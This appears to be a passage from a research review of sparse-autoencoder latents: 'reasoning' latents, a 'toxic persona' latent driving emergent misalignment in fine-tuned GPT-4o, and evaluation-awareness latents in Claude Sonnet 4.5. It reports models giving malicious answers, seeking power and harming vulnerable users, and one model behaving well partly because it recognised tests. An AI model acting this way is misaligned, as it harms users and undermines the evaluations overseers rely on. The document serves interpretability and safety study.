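None of these experiments tested whether editing an SAE latent activates a pathway the model does not normally use. Makelov and colleagues, Tanyel and Ayvaz, and Liu and Chen studied whole activations, learned subspaces or simple directions such as differences between averages. Grant and colleagues included an SAE but measured only how far its full reconstructions diverge from natural activations. Any conclusion about latents therefore has to be inferred from how SAEs differ from DAS.

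The main difference is that SAE training doesn't reward changes to the output. In the toy network, every natural value of $(h_1, h_2)$ lies on the line $h_2 = 0$. A single latent whose decoder direction is the diagonal would reconstruct these values badly, so training would favour the direction $(1, 0)$ instead. Swapping a latent with that direction doesn't change the output, which is the right result.

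Delisle and Tan described pairs of latents in TopK SAEs that partly cancel each other. Ablating one latent leaves behind the part of the other that it normally cancels. If the unedited model never produces that part but later layers respond to it, the ablation opens a dormant pathway, even though nobody trained the SAE on the model's output. These latents often ranked near the top by ablation effect, so choosing latents that way can favour misleading ones.

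Choosing latents by their effect also restores some of the freedom that DAS has. A researcher who tests a short list of latents, fixed in advance, is unlikely to find a misleading combination. The masks used with RAVEL are trained to select, from tens of thousands of latents, those that produce the right answers. Their risk of finding a misleading combination is probably between that of a fixed list and that of DAS, which is another reason to run the same mask training on a random dictionary.

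The evidence on directions not trained with DAS is fairly reassuring. In Tanyel and Ayvaz's experiments inside the network, editing along the difference between average activations had 0.88 times the total effect of swapping whole activations. The direction halfway between this difference and the average gradient was also not trained with DAS, but it had 2.11 times the effect of the swaps. Whether an edit has a larger effect than the swap therefore depends on the direction, and this seems less likely for a direction chosen from activations alone. Liu and Chen tested differences between average activations in unmodified models and found an HPC above 1 in at most 0.2% of successes, even though they scaled some of the differences up to five times. A latent chosen by its activations is more like these differences than like a direction trained with DAS, so the risk is probably small for most such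 latents.

That risk should be higher if the model has a pathway that a strong edit can reach. Liu and Chen also trained DAS on models before adding the planted pathways, so DAS couldn't have learned to use them. They then applied the directions at up to four times their natural strength. On the pronoun task, 31–77% of the successes depended mainly on planted pathways that could push neurons out of range. Published steering experiments often use larger multiples.

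For swaps at natural values, whole-activation patching can serve as a reference for latents as well. The difference between two activations is the sum of the differences in their latents and their error terms:

$$\Delta = \sum_j \left(z_j^{source} - z_j\right) d_j + \left(e^{source} - e\right)$$

To first order, the effects of swapping the latents and the error term separately add up to the effect of swapping the whole activation. If swapping three "country" latents changes an answer more than swapping the whole activation does, other latents or the error term must offset part of their effect. The researcher can identify which by swapping those too. Steering has no source activation to compare with, so it needs a test such as HPC on later layers.

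An activation can be unnatural even if every latent has a natural value. Copying one latent's value from a Tokyo prompt into a Paris prompt leaves every latent within its usual range, but the model may never produce that combination without the edit. If the later neurons also stay within their usual ranges, the swap resembles the planted pathways that Liu and Chen's tests had the most trouble detecting.

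## Latents labelled "reasoning" that respond to words

An edit can work through the model's ordinary pathways and still mislead researchers if they have mislabelled the latent. This is a particular risk for latents labelled "reasoning". Models such as DeepSeek-R1 write out long working full of words like "wait", "however" and "alternatively" before they answer. A latent that responds only to these words would be more active on reasoning than on other text, and steering with it might make the model write them more often. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether latents that researchers would normally label "reasoning" respond to anything more than such wording.

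### Choosing latents by contrast

Researchers usually find these latents by comparing activations on reasoning and non-reasoning text. Ma and colleagues took 1,000 passages of written-out reasoning and 1,000 passages of general web text, each 64 tokens long, and recorded every latent's highest activation in each passage. They then ranked the latents by Cohen's $d$, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations:

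$$d = \frac{\bar{a}_{R} - \bar{a}_{NR}}{s}$$

Here $\bar{a}_R$ and $\bar{a}_{NR}$ are the latent's average values on reasoning and non-reasoning passages, and $s$ is the pooled standard deviation. A latent that averages 3 on reasoning and 1 on other text, with a standard deviation of 2.5, has a $d$ of 0.8. Ma and colleagues kept the top 100 latents as candidates.

The main experiments covered 14 settings: seven combinations of model and layer, each tested on a dataset of hard mathematics problems and a dataset of general questions. The candidates' average $d$ was between 0.68 and 1.04, which by convention is a medium to large difference. But their activations on reasoning and ordinary passages still overlapped a lot. In one setting with an average $d$ of 0.83, a reasoning passage activated a candidate more strongly than an ordinary passage only about 67% of the time. The two datasets also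 produced different lists of candidates. In the Gemma-3 models, only 11 to 32 of the top 100 latents were the same for both datasets, although a latent for reasoning in general should appear on both lists.

Ma and colleagues call a latent a genuine reasoning latent only if it meets three criteria:

- It activates reliably on reasoning and much less on other text.
- It doesn't activate on other text just because that text contains phrases typical of reasoning.
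- It stays active when someone rewords the reasoning without changing its logic.

Ranking by Cohen's $d$ tests only the first.

### Why a sparse code might keep the cue

Ma and colleagues also prove a theorem that suggests why word detectors might do well in this ranking. They write the activation on a reasoning passage as

$$h = a v_1 + b g$$

The direction $v_1$ represents a cue that is the same in every passage, such as the word "wait". The vector $g$ represents the content, which varies between passages. It is random, with an average squared length of 1 spread evenly over the other $k-1$ directions. The dictionary contains all $k$ directions, so without a sparsity penalty it would reconstruct $h$ perfectly.

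An L1 penalty, which charges $\lambda$ per unit of activation, shrinks every activation by $\lambda/2$ and sets anything smaller than that to zero. The cue loses little because it is concentrated in one direction. The content is spread so thinly that most of it falls below the cutoff. If $z_2, \dots, z_k$ are the activations that represent the content, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=2}^{k} z_i^2\right] \leq b^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

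Suppose $a = b = 1$, $\lambda = 0.5$ and the content has 100 directions. The cue's activation falls from 1 to 0.75. The content's coordinates have a standard deviation of 0.1, and only those larger than 0.25 survive, so $u = 2.5$ and at most 1.4% of the content's squared length remains. With 400 directions, less than one millionth remains. Unlike absorption, this loss doesn't require one latent to take over another's role.

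The theorem depends heavily on each passage's content being spread over many directions. If each passage used only one of the 100 directions, at full strength, the penalty would leave that activation at 0.75, the same as the cue. The contrast would still favour the cue, because each content latent would fire on only 1% of passages. The theorem also assumes that reasoning has no stable direction apart from the cue, so it is not evidence that real models lack one. Ma and colleagues present it as motivation for their tests rather than a full account of SAE training.

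### Inserting a few words into ordinary text

To test the second criterion, Ma and colleagues found the tokens that most activated each candidate latent and inserted three of them into ordinary passages. They also inserted short sequences of two or three tokens, tried several positions, and classified each latent by its largest response. The table gives the results for the 14 main settings.

| Response to the inserted tokens | Cohen's $d$ | Average share of candidates | Range |
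|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.8 or more | 44% | 23–66% |
| Medium | 0.5–0.8 | 12% | 6–16% |
| Small | 0.2–0.5 | 18% | 14–25% |
| Negligible | below 0.2, or not significant | 26% | 10–55% |

Between 45% and 90% of candidates therefore responded at least weakly. The abstract gives this range for all 22 configurations, but some of the eight in the appendices fall outside it. The share was 43% in two configurations with Gemma-2 models, and 95% and 96% in two that ranked latents by other measures. At most 8% of candidates in the Gemma-2 models had large responses.

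A latent can respond to inserted words even if those words don't account for all of its activity on reasoning. In one setting, the candidates' mean activation was 417 on ordinary text, 550 after the insertion and 558 on reasoning. Ma and colleagues describe the last two means as showing parity. But the medians were 26, 69 and 144, so for a typical activation the insertion covered about a third of the gap between ordinary text and reasoning. The means are probably high because a few latents have very large activations.

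The experiment would also be stronger with a control that inserts unrelated words in the same places. In that same setting, adding the tokens at the start of the passage produced the largest response for about 70% of latents, so some of the response could come from changing how the passage begins.

### Counterexamples written by another model

Inserting tokens can't rule out that a latent detects a longer pattern, such as a style of writing. For candidate latents whose response to the inserted tokens was negligible, Ma and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to guess what each latent detected and to write two kinds of counterexample. The first was non-reasoning text meant to activate the latent to more than half its highest value on reasoning text. The second was a paraphrase of reasoning meant to keep the activation below 5% of that value.

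For example, latent 1123 in Gemma-3-4B was active on a first-person solution to a problem about how many stickers Jane has left after giving some away. Gemini generated the hypothesis that the latent detects "I" together with words such as "first", "next" and "thoroughly". The latent responded strongly to a passage that began "To serve the colony effectively, I first comprehensively filtered the water supply." It didn't respond to a paraphrase of the sticker solution that kept the subtraction but left out the first-person planning.

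Ma and colleagues tested 248 latents from the main settings and 126 from the other settings in this way, and classified none as genuine. The counterexamples weren't especially hard to find. Each round produced five candidates of each kind, and the search typically needed only two rounds to find three that worked.

Some of the paraphrases are less convincing. In another passage that activated latent 1123, the writer considers which areas of AI research have recently attracted attention. The paraphrase says that generative AI is advancing rapidly, which keeps the topic but drops the deliberation, so a reasoning latent could reasonably not activate on it. Gemini also wrote the counterexamples it used to make the final classification. Running the same search on latents with undisputed labels would show how often a good label fails this test.

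The criteria are also strict about what counts as reasoning. A latent for one operation, such as noticing a contradiction, would not activate on most reasoning passages and might never reach the top 100. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that information about reasoning could be spread over many latents, or that one latent could respond to both a cue and some part of the reasoning. Their results count against labelling the individual latents they tested "reasoning", but not against the possibility that SAEs represent reasoning in some other way.

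The SAE's training may be part of the problem. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on activations averaged over passages of 32 to 512 tokens. They chose one latent for backtracking (abandoning an earlier step), fixed its detection threshold, and then tested it on passages that still described backtracking but no longer contained cues such as "wait". The latent detected 66% of them, compared with less than 5% for latents from two ordinary token-level SAEs. This suggests that the model's activations contain information about backtracking beyond the usual words, and that token-level SAEs may fail to isolate it in one latent. But the test measured only detection, so it doesn't show that the model uses the latent to backtrack.

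### When steering changes accuracy

Ma and colleagues also steered Gemma-3-12B with its three highest-ranked latents, adding twice each latent's maximum activation. The table gives accuracy in percent on AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

| Latent | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 37.9 |
| 1053 | 20.0 | 13.6 |
| 0 | 10.0 | 20.2 |
| 578 | 26.7 | 33.3 |

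Two of the latents caused large losses in accuracy, although these changes are called "minimal" in the abstract. With four options per question, 13.6% on GPQA is well below the 25% expected from guessing, so the model probably often failed to give a usable answer. Steering with these latents clearly affects the output, but the losses don't show what the latents represent.

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, used the same steering formula and strength on a version of DeepSeek-R1. They scored latents by their activity around ten words associated with reasoning, then examined the top 200 by hand and kept 46 that seemed to represent uncertainty, exploration or reflection. Steering each of the seven latents in their published comparison raised accuracy on AIME, from 53.3% to between 56.7% and 66.7%. Steering six of them also raised accuracy on GPQA,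 by one to four percentage points.

These results are compatible with the failures in Gemma, because the models and latents were different. Ma and colleagues tested the SAE that Galichin and colleagues had trained, but they chose latents from it by Cohen's $d$, so they didn't directly test the 46 that Galichin and colleagues had examined by hand. The improvements are also uncertain. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the largest gain is four more correct answers. On a larger mathematics test, only 9 of the 46 latents improved accuracy by at least half a percentage point.

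Longer outputs can't explain all of the gains. The latent with the largest gain on AIME, labelled "uncertainty", shortened the model's average output from 12,400 tokens to 12,000. Its effect could still come from word choice, because what a reasoning model writes affects what it does next.

In *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect on reasoning from the effect on word choice. They chose latents that promote keywords for a reasoning strategy, such as backtracking, and ranked them by how well steering with them produced the strategy. They then compared steering with these latents to raising the probability of the keywords directly. On AIME problems, judges found the strategy clearer than in unsteered text in 76% of cases with latents and 41% with keywords. In one example, promoting the word "another"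 made the model write "another value" while continuing the same check, whereas steering with the latent made it try a different approach.

Fang and colleagues conclude that the latents represent more than keywords. However, their main experiments steer at the last layer, where the added direction mostly changes the next token's probabilities, so it can affect later reasoning almost entirely through the words the model writes. The latent may work better than the keyword list simply because it changes the probabilities of many more words. Steering also worked in several earlier layers of Qwen3-8B, where the added direction could affect more of the model's computation.

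They also took working that had led to wrong answers and continued it. Averaged over two models and three benchmarks, adding "wait" alone corrected about 10% of the answers, while adding "wait" and steering corrected about 17%. A separately trained classifier chose which strategy to steer towards, so some of this gain may come from the classifier's choices.

Other edits of reasoning latents are also hard to interpret. In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein took latents from runs where the model wrote out its working and copied them into runs where it did not. This raised the log-probability of the answer, but the copied latents might contain intermediate results or only signal that an answer should come next. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) found that suppressing prominent reasoning latents severely impaired formal output, and concluded that reasoning and formatting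 share latents, but general damage to the model could produce the same result.

### The label and the effect

Ma and colleagues' three criteria all concern which texts activate a latent, not how later layers use it. A latent that fires only on "wait" would fail the criteria even if later layers responded to it by rechecking the previous step for mistakes. Apart from their steering experiment, Ma and colleagues changed the text and not the latents, so they can't rule out such a latent.

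Ablation could test whether a model uses a latent that fires only on "wait" to correct errors. Suppose the model corrects a planted arithmetic error 60% of the time when the next word is "wait", and researchers ablate the latent but leave the word in place. If the correction rate falls to 30%, and ablating other latents active on "wait" has no such effect, the model probably uses this one to correct errors. That would support a natural-mechanism claim, but "reasoning" would still be too broad a label for the latent.

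The accuracy gains don't show that a latent represents reasoning either. If a latent only makes the model write "wait", steering with it could still lead to more rechecking and more correct answers. Researchers could test for this by steering while preventing the model from writing "wait" and similar words. Steering should then lose most of its effect if the latent only promotes the word, but should still make the model abandon faulty steps if the latent represents backtracking.

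## The "toxic persona" latent in GPT-4o

The evidence for most "reasoning" labels is a contrast between two kinds of text. Researchers at OpenAI had more varied evidence for a latent in GPT-4o that they labelled "toxic persona" and used to explain emergent misalignment. A model fine-tuned (trained further) on narrowly harmful examples, such as insecure code, can begin to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment because nothing in the training examples requires the wider behaviour.

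Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of either insecure code or wrong advice in one of eight subjects. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, the model answered a request for ways to make money quickly with "Rob a bank" and "Start a Ponzi scheme". They gave each model 44 open-ended prompts and calculated a misalignment score, the share of answers that another model judged to be malicious or to encourage illegal or unethical acts. The original GPT-4o scored 0%.

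### From 2.1 million latents to ten

Wang and colleagues used an SAE with 2.1 million latents, trained on a middle layer of the GPT-4o base model. They ran the 44 prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning and calculated how much each latent's average activation had risen:

$$\Delta_j = \bar{z}_j^{\,after} - \bar{z}_j^{\,before}$$

They averaged this rise over nine fine-tuned models, one trained on insecure code and eight on obviously wrong advice, and numbered the latents by rank. The "toxic persona" latent, #10, had the tenth-largest average rise.

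Steering with all 2.1 million latents would have taken too much compute, so the researchers used the top 1,000. They steered the original GPT-4o with each one by adding, at every token, a vector 0.4 times as long as a typical activation. For each of the 40 latents that produced the most misalignment, they tried 15 strengths and chose the highest at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent. They kept the ten latents with the highest misalignment scores at these strengths. Because the strength was chosen separately for each latent, the scores compare how much misalignment each can produce within that limit, not how much it produces per unit of steering.

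Ranking latents by change in activation can discard ones that have larger effects. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, tried ranking by effect instead. They took a model fine-tuned on wrong health advice and collected 35 pairs of answers, each pairing a misaligned and an aligned answer to the same prompt. They used gradients to estimate how much each latent's direction had contributed to each answer, a form of intervention attribution, and ranked latents by the difference in contribution between the misaligned and aligned answers. More of the top 100 latents in this ranking could steer a model towards or away from misalignment than of the top 100 by change in activation.

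### Adding and subtracting the latent

Steering the original GPT-4o with latent #10 raised its misalignment score from 0% to 57%. Fine-tuning on wrong advice produced scores of 56–71% in the eight models that Wang and colleagues compared, and fine-tuning on insecure code produced 20%. Steering with the next three latents, all related to sarcasm, produced scores of 43%, 38% and 23%. A latent for descriptions of "what not to do" produced 15%, and the other five produced 6–9%.

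Wang and colleagues also subtracted latent #10's direction from the fine-tuned models, which reduced their misalignment. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that this removed nearly all of the misalignment caused by insecure code but left some of that caused by wrong legal advice.

Together, the two results are strong evidence for an effect claim. A direction that only damaged the model could hardly make one model malicious and, with its sign reversed, make another behave well. But subtracting a direction isn't the same as undoing what fine-tuning did. Suppose fine-tuning raises a latent's activation from 1 to 3. Undoing that would subtract 2, but steering might subtract 10, leaving the equivalent of −7, a value no latent can take. The model might then behave better because the edit pushed it hard in the opposite direction, even if the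 rise from 1 to 3 had no effect on its behavior.

Researchers can also suppress misalignment without editing latent #10. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a blog post from December 2025, examined latents whose activation fell after fine-tuning. The latent with the largest drop is most active on the marker that opens the assistant's reply. Adding its direction back brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in every misaligned model, a stronger effect than any other latent had. Suppressing misalignment by editing a latent therefore doesn't show what caused the misalignment.

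The reverse edit separates the two kinds of latent better. Many of the latents that restored good behaviour caused only limited misalignment when subtracted from the original model, whereas the persona latents could both cause misalignment and restore good behaviour. OpenAI concludes that the persona latents drive misalignment and the assistant latents protect against it. This fits the steering results, though the edits may have been much larger than the natural change in a single latent.

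### How the latent got its label

Wang and colleagues based the label "toxic persona" on the text that activates latent #10 and on the effects of its decoder direction. In web text, the latent is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as German airmen in the Second World War laughing about their bombing raids. In chat data, it is most active on offensive passages and on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Its decoder direction promotes words such as "killing" and "executions", and steering with it makes GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character.

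They tested the "persona" part of the label on 15,000 jailbreak prompts and 15,000 harmless instructions. Some jailbreaks tell the model to take on a character without rules, while others use different tricks, such as presenting a harmful request as historical research. The latent's highest activation distinguished persona jailbreaks from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.96 and from other jailbreaks with an AUROC of 0.93. A latent for harmful requests in general should have been worse at separating the two kinds of jailbreak.

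The latent also seems less likely to be a word detector than the "reasoning" latents that Ma and colleagues tested, because its strongest activations within a document often fall on tokens with no obvious connection to toxicity. Still, it would be useful to test this as Ma and colleagues did for reasoning, by inserting violent words into harmless text and rewriting a villain's speech without them.

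Other labels may fit the same behaviour. The strongest latent in Dupre la Tour and Mossing's study was most active on heated political commentary, and they called it "provocative". Steering an aligned model with it raised misalignment by 53 points, close to the effect of latent #10 in the earlier study. It also raised inappropriate endorsement of a user's beliefs by 40 points, more than any other latent did. Aggressive rhetoric may therefore produce many of the answers that a judge counts as misaligned, without a distinct toxic character.

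Some of the evidence for personas doesn't involve SAEs. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward versions of another OpenAI model, o3-mini, for wrong advice. In their written reasoning, these models sometimes mentioned playing a character other than ChatGPT, such as a "bad boy persona", and they did so more often than models rewarded for correct advice. This supports the persona explanation in general, but it can't show that latent #10 represents such a character in GPT-4o.

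### What happens without steering

Latent #10's activation rises in fine-tuned models that nobody has edited, which is evidence that steering alone could not provide. The rise perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. For the nine models used to rank the latents, this separation is partly a result of how the latent was selected. The latent also separated the models trained on subtly wrong advice, which are a fairer test because they played no part in the ranking.

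Wang and colleagues also found a reason why training would raise the latent's activation. When they steered the original GPT-4o with latent #10, its loss on the fine-tuning answers fell for every set of wrong advice and rose for almost every set of correct advice. Their explanation is that the base model learned to imitate many characters, including malicious ones, from its training text. Strengthening such a character makes wrong advice more likely, which lowers the loss, but also brings out the character's other behaviour.

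However, the latent can become more active without measurable misalignment. When only 5% of the training examples were wrong, latent #10 was clearly more active, but the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared with 25% wrong examples for health advice and 75% for code. The latent was also more active in a version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on coding tests, which scored 0% as well. Wang and colleagues see this as a possible early warning of misalignment. It also means that a small rise from training is not enough to cause measurable misalignment, although a larger one might be.

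A direct test would set latent #10 in the original model to the value it takes in a fine-tuned model on the same text, and make the opposite swap in the fine-tuned model. Che and Li's installation and removal measures would then show how much of the difference in behaviour the latent accounts for. Wang and colleagues instead chose the strongest steering that kept the answers coherent. OpenAI notes that steering with a single vector can feel like a "blunt instrument", because the answers sometimes end abruptly at strengths that produce misalignment.

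The closest existing result comes from a direction found without an SAE. According to Wang and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues (2025) computed this direction as the difference between a smaller model's average activations on misaligned and aligned answers, and ablating it made many different misaligned models more aligned. This supports the natural-mechanism claim for that direction, but not for latent #10.

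### Twelve behaviours and no matching latent

Wang and colleagues tested the steered and fine-tuned models on a wider set of prompts to see whether one latent could explain everything that fine-tuning had changed. The table shows some of the scores, in percent. The health model was trained on obviously wrong advice.

| Behaviour | Toxic persona (#10) | Sarcastic advice (#89) | Sarcasm and satire (#31) | Health model | Code model |
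|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall misalignment | 57 | 43 | 38 | 60 | 20 |
| Seeking power | 68 | 63 | 78 | 67 | 33 |
| Recommending illegal acts | 54 | 76 | 43 | 96 | 14 |
| Inventing facts | 16 | 38 | 81 | 100 | 68 |
| Giving wrong facts | 0 | 0 | 22 | 84 | 12 |
| Harming vulnerable users | 34 | 57 | 59 | 88 | 22 |
| Pretending to use tools | 6 | 12 | 33 | 70 | 5 |

Steering with latent #10 gives an overall score close to the health model's, but it produces no wrong facts. It produces far more illegal recommendations than the code model and far fewer invented facts, so changing the steering strength couldn't fix both differences. None of the ten latents matched any fine-tuned model's profile.

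These differences rule out the claim that latent #10 accounts for everything that fine-tuning changed. They are weaker evidence against the narrower claim that it accounts for the malicious answers. The health model was trained to give wrong facts, so it could have learned that habit separately while the latent produced the malice. But the narrower claim also has problems, because subtracting latent #10 left some misalignment in the legal-advice model, and latents for the ordinary assistant fell as latent #10 rose.

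A combination of latents might do better. Models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd answers than models trained on subtly wrong advice, and their "sarcasm in fiction" latent was more active. Steering with that latent also produced the most absurd answers of the ten latents. Wang and colleagues call this suggestive, and they had only one training run per dataset for the comparison.

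The SAE also limits any claim that the explanation is complete, because Wang and colleagues trained it on the base model. They expected the important concepts to have formed before fine-tuning. If fine-tuning created something new, the SAE would have no latent for it, and the change would end up in the error term or spread across unrelated latents.

### Were the tests independent?

Wang and colleagues used the same 44 prompts to select the ten latents and to measure their main effect. If they had tested 1,000 latents with no effect, a few could have looked effective by chance. Chance can't plausibly explain a rise from 0% to 57%, but it could have inflated scores of 6%.

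They made two partial checks. First, they recalculated the changes in activation on 100 examples from each fine-tuning dataset instead of the 44 prompts. Latent #10 ranked 58th, and the three main sarcasm latents ranked 45th, 47th and 73rd, so all four would still have made the top 1,000. Second, they tested the behaviours in the table on 179 prompts, though some of these overlap with the original ones. A simple improvement would have been to select the latents by steering on half of the prompts and measure them on the other half.

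The ten latents also overlap, so they don't count as ten separate discoveries. Their decoder directions are more similar to one another than those of random latents are, and the four most similar ones all relate to sarcasm. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, steering at a strength of 0.4 along one also moves the activation by 0.2 along the other. The successes of several sarcasm latents might therefore come from one shared direction. Wang and colleagues note that the directions aren't equivalent, and the latents' different behaviour profiles support this.

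Their appendices compare the ten latents with random ones only by cosine similarity, not by steering with both at equal strength. The ten latents' scores vary widely, which is some evidence that the choice of latent matters. Dupre la Tour and Mossing later plotted the typical effects of steering with random latents beside their own results.

### The same search in open models

Arditi and Chen's *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* (2025) repeated the search in models whose weights anyone can download. To screen latents with little compute, they steered models on multiple-choice questions, such as whether to keep the cash in a lost wallet, and measured the probability of the bad answer.

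In a larger study from August 2026, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. They compared each one with a version fine-tuned on good advice in the same subject, so that changes due to the subject would cancel out. From the 200 latents with the largest rises and the 200 with the largest falls in each subject, they picked about 30 per model whose descriptions suggested a connection with misalignment. They then used these latents to steer the models trained on good advice. The next table shows the misalignment rate for the best latent, with incoherence limited to 10%, beside the highest rate that fine-tuning produced.

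| Model | Latents chosen | Latents that caused misalignment | Best latent | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 24.6% | 27.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16.3% | 26.7% |

The best latent in Gemma 3 responds to attempts to turn the assistant into an "evil" or "uncensored" character, much like latent #10 in GPT-4o. Arditi and Chen had already found three of the four effective latents in Llama. So the effect isn't specific to GPT-4o. Latents drawn at random from the same pools almost never caused coherent misalignment. But only about 20% of the latents with suitable descriptions worked, and how much a latent rose after fine-tuning didn't predict how strongly it could steer the model.

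In GPT-4o, one latent could both cause and reduce misalignment. In the open models, the latents that caused the most misalignment did not always remove it. The strongest ones in Gemma 2 and Qwen failed to suppress misalignment across the three subjects, while another latent in Gemma 2 reduced it to nearly 1%. Adding back latents that had fallen after fine-tuning also reduced misalignment. One for the assistant's role lowered it in Llama's medical model from 22.9% to 1.7%. A researcher who had steered only the aligned models would have picked the wrong latents to explain the effects of fine-tuning in Gemma 2 and Qwen.

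Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for those that most activated 23 of the effective latents. Many were about villains, domination or manipulation. Fine-tuning each model on the top 1,000 documents for one of its latents made that latent more active in 21 of 23 cases. Yet in follow-up tests with three latents, training on human-written documents did not produce coherent misalignment, even after another model had tidied them into prompt-answer pairs. Training on new prompts and answers that a model wrote based on the same documents produced misalignment rates of up to 10.8%, with less than 10% incoherence.

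These results are further evidence that raising a latent is not sufficient. However, the human-written documents may have raised the latents too little, and training on web text damaged the models' basic ability to answer questions. Vetter and colleagues suggest that misaligned fine-tuning might attach an existing persona to the assistant's role, while ordinary web text would not.

### Why some researchers steer and don't ablate

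*Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) studied ordinary personas in Gemma 3 4B by comparing the latents active when the model answers as the assistant, plays an assigned role (a janitor, a teacher, a robot or a dog) or writes a story. Latents for the assistant's traits, such as reassuring the user, often stayed active in the assigned roles but were almost inactive in stories. The model may therefore play a role by adding to the assistant rather than replacing it. Two other latents were active in most role-play and in stories the model was asked to write, but rarely in ordinary replies. Subtracting their directions made the model talk like an assistant describing a character.

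Danilov and colleagues relied on steering because, in a preliminary check, ablating a single latent rarely changed the behaviour they associated with it. They explain that other latents, or the same information at other tokens, take its place. This is a real reason why single ablations understate a latent's role, but the check would have had the same result if the model didn't use the latent for that behaviour. Steering can't show which explanation is right. They acknowledge that steering creates unnatural activations, and they steered at twice each latent's highest observed activation.

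A better test would be to ablate all the latents thought to share a role, at every token. If this removed the behaviour, but ablating an equally active group of other latents did not, redundancy would explain why ablating single latents had failed.

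## Evaluation-awareness latents in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic has edited latents to find out why a model behaved well, much as OpenAI edited persona latents to find the cause of bad behaviour. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic placed the model in invented situations where it could do something harmful. The model rarely did, but it often wrote that the situation looked like a test. If it behaves well partly because it recognises tests, these results overstate how well it will behave in ordinary use.

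Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 uses the term *evaluation awareness* for a model's recognition that it is being tested, and calls this awareness "verbalized" when the model writes it down. Discarding every transcript that mentions a test would remove all cases of evaluation awareness only if the model always verbalized it. The system card therefore describes experiments on the model's activations.

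### Comparing two snapshots

The researchers trained an SAE on the middle layer of a snapshot, a copy of the model saved partway through post-training (the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant). The SAE worked about equally well on other snapshots, so they used it to compare an early snapshot with the final model. For each of several sets of prompts, they ranked the latents by how much their average activation rose between the two.

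One set contained "synthetic honeypots", machine-written scenarios in which the model works as an agent and has both a motive and an opportunity to misbehave. Others tested for research sabotage, financial crimes and blackmail. Four latents that had risen on these sets stood out:

| Label | Text that activates it | Words it promotes |
|---|---|---|
| Fake or suspicious content | false statements, invented terms | "fake", "fraud", "suspicious" |
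| Fictional content and entities | fiction | "fictional" |
| Machine-generated text | boilerplate, nonsense | "lorem" |
| Rationalism and AI safety | discussions of AI safety | "AI", "Reddit" |

The "Fake or suspicious content" latent had the largest rise in activation of any latent on both the honeypots and the research-sabotage set. On the honeypots, the researchers measured activations only on the prompts, so the model's own remarks about tests can't explain the rise. Activations hardly changed on ordinary documents.

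The researchers also chose latents partly by their labels. The ten latents that rose most on the honeypots included one for colons after JSON field names and one for JavaScript code, and the researchers pursued neither. The honeypots also closely resembled scenarios used in training, so some latents might have risen only because they respond to the style of those scenarios.

A second comparison didn't need an SAE. The researchers exaggerated the difference between the outputs of Sonnet 4.5 and an older model, Claude Sonnet 4:

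$$\ell = \ell_{new} + \alpha\,(\ell_{new} - \ell_{old})$$

Here $\ell_{new}$ and $\ell_{old}$ are the logits that the two models give a token. If they are 2 and 1, setting $\alpha = 1$ raises the logit to 3. The exaggerated model mentioned tests more often on the honeypots, and often earlier in its answer. This confirms that Sonnet 4.5 is more inclined than Sonnet 4 to mention tests, but it doesn't confirm that the four latents are responsible.

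### Inhibiting the latents

To test the effect on behaviour, the researchers inhibited 14 directions, one at a time. Ten were the decoder directions of SAE latents, the four in the table and six others with labels such as "living in a simulation or dream" and "lessons or tests from fate or God". The other four were contrastive vectors, each calculated by subtracting the activation at the end of one prompt from the activation at the end of another. One pair of prompts was "The following is a fictional scenario." and "The following is a real scenario."

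Inhibiting a direction means steering against it at every token. Within an experiment, the researchers scaled every latent's direction to the same multiple of the average activation length at that layer. Subtracting this amount can leave the equivalent of a negative activation, as with OpenAI's subtraction of latent #10. The researchers chose the strength by trial and error, looking for the largest visible effects that didn't seriously degrade the output. They excluded garbled transcripts.

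As a control, they subtracted the directions of ten random latents, scaled to the same length. If any change of that size made the model misbehave, subtracting these directions should have done so too. This control is fair for the ten chosen latents but not for the contrastive vectors, which varied in length.

The table shows the results on three sets of scenarios.

| Scenarios | Mentioned a test, no edit | Misaligned actions, no edit | Misaligned actions, strongest inhibition |
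|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the honeypots, inhibiting any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests significantly less often. Most directions produced misaligned actions in 1–5% of scenarios or in none. Inhibiting ten random latents reduced mentions of tests by less and produced no misaligned actions in roughly 1,000 runs (100 prompts per latent). Chance therefore can't plausibly explain eight or nine misaligned actions in 100 runs, but it could explain the weakest results, where a direction produced only one.

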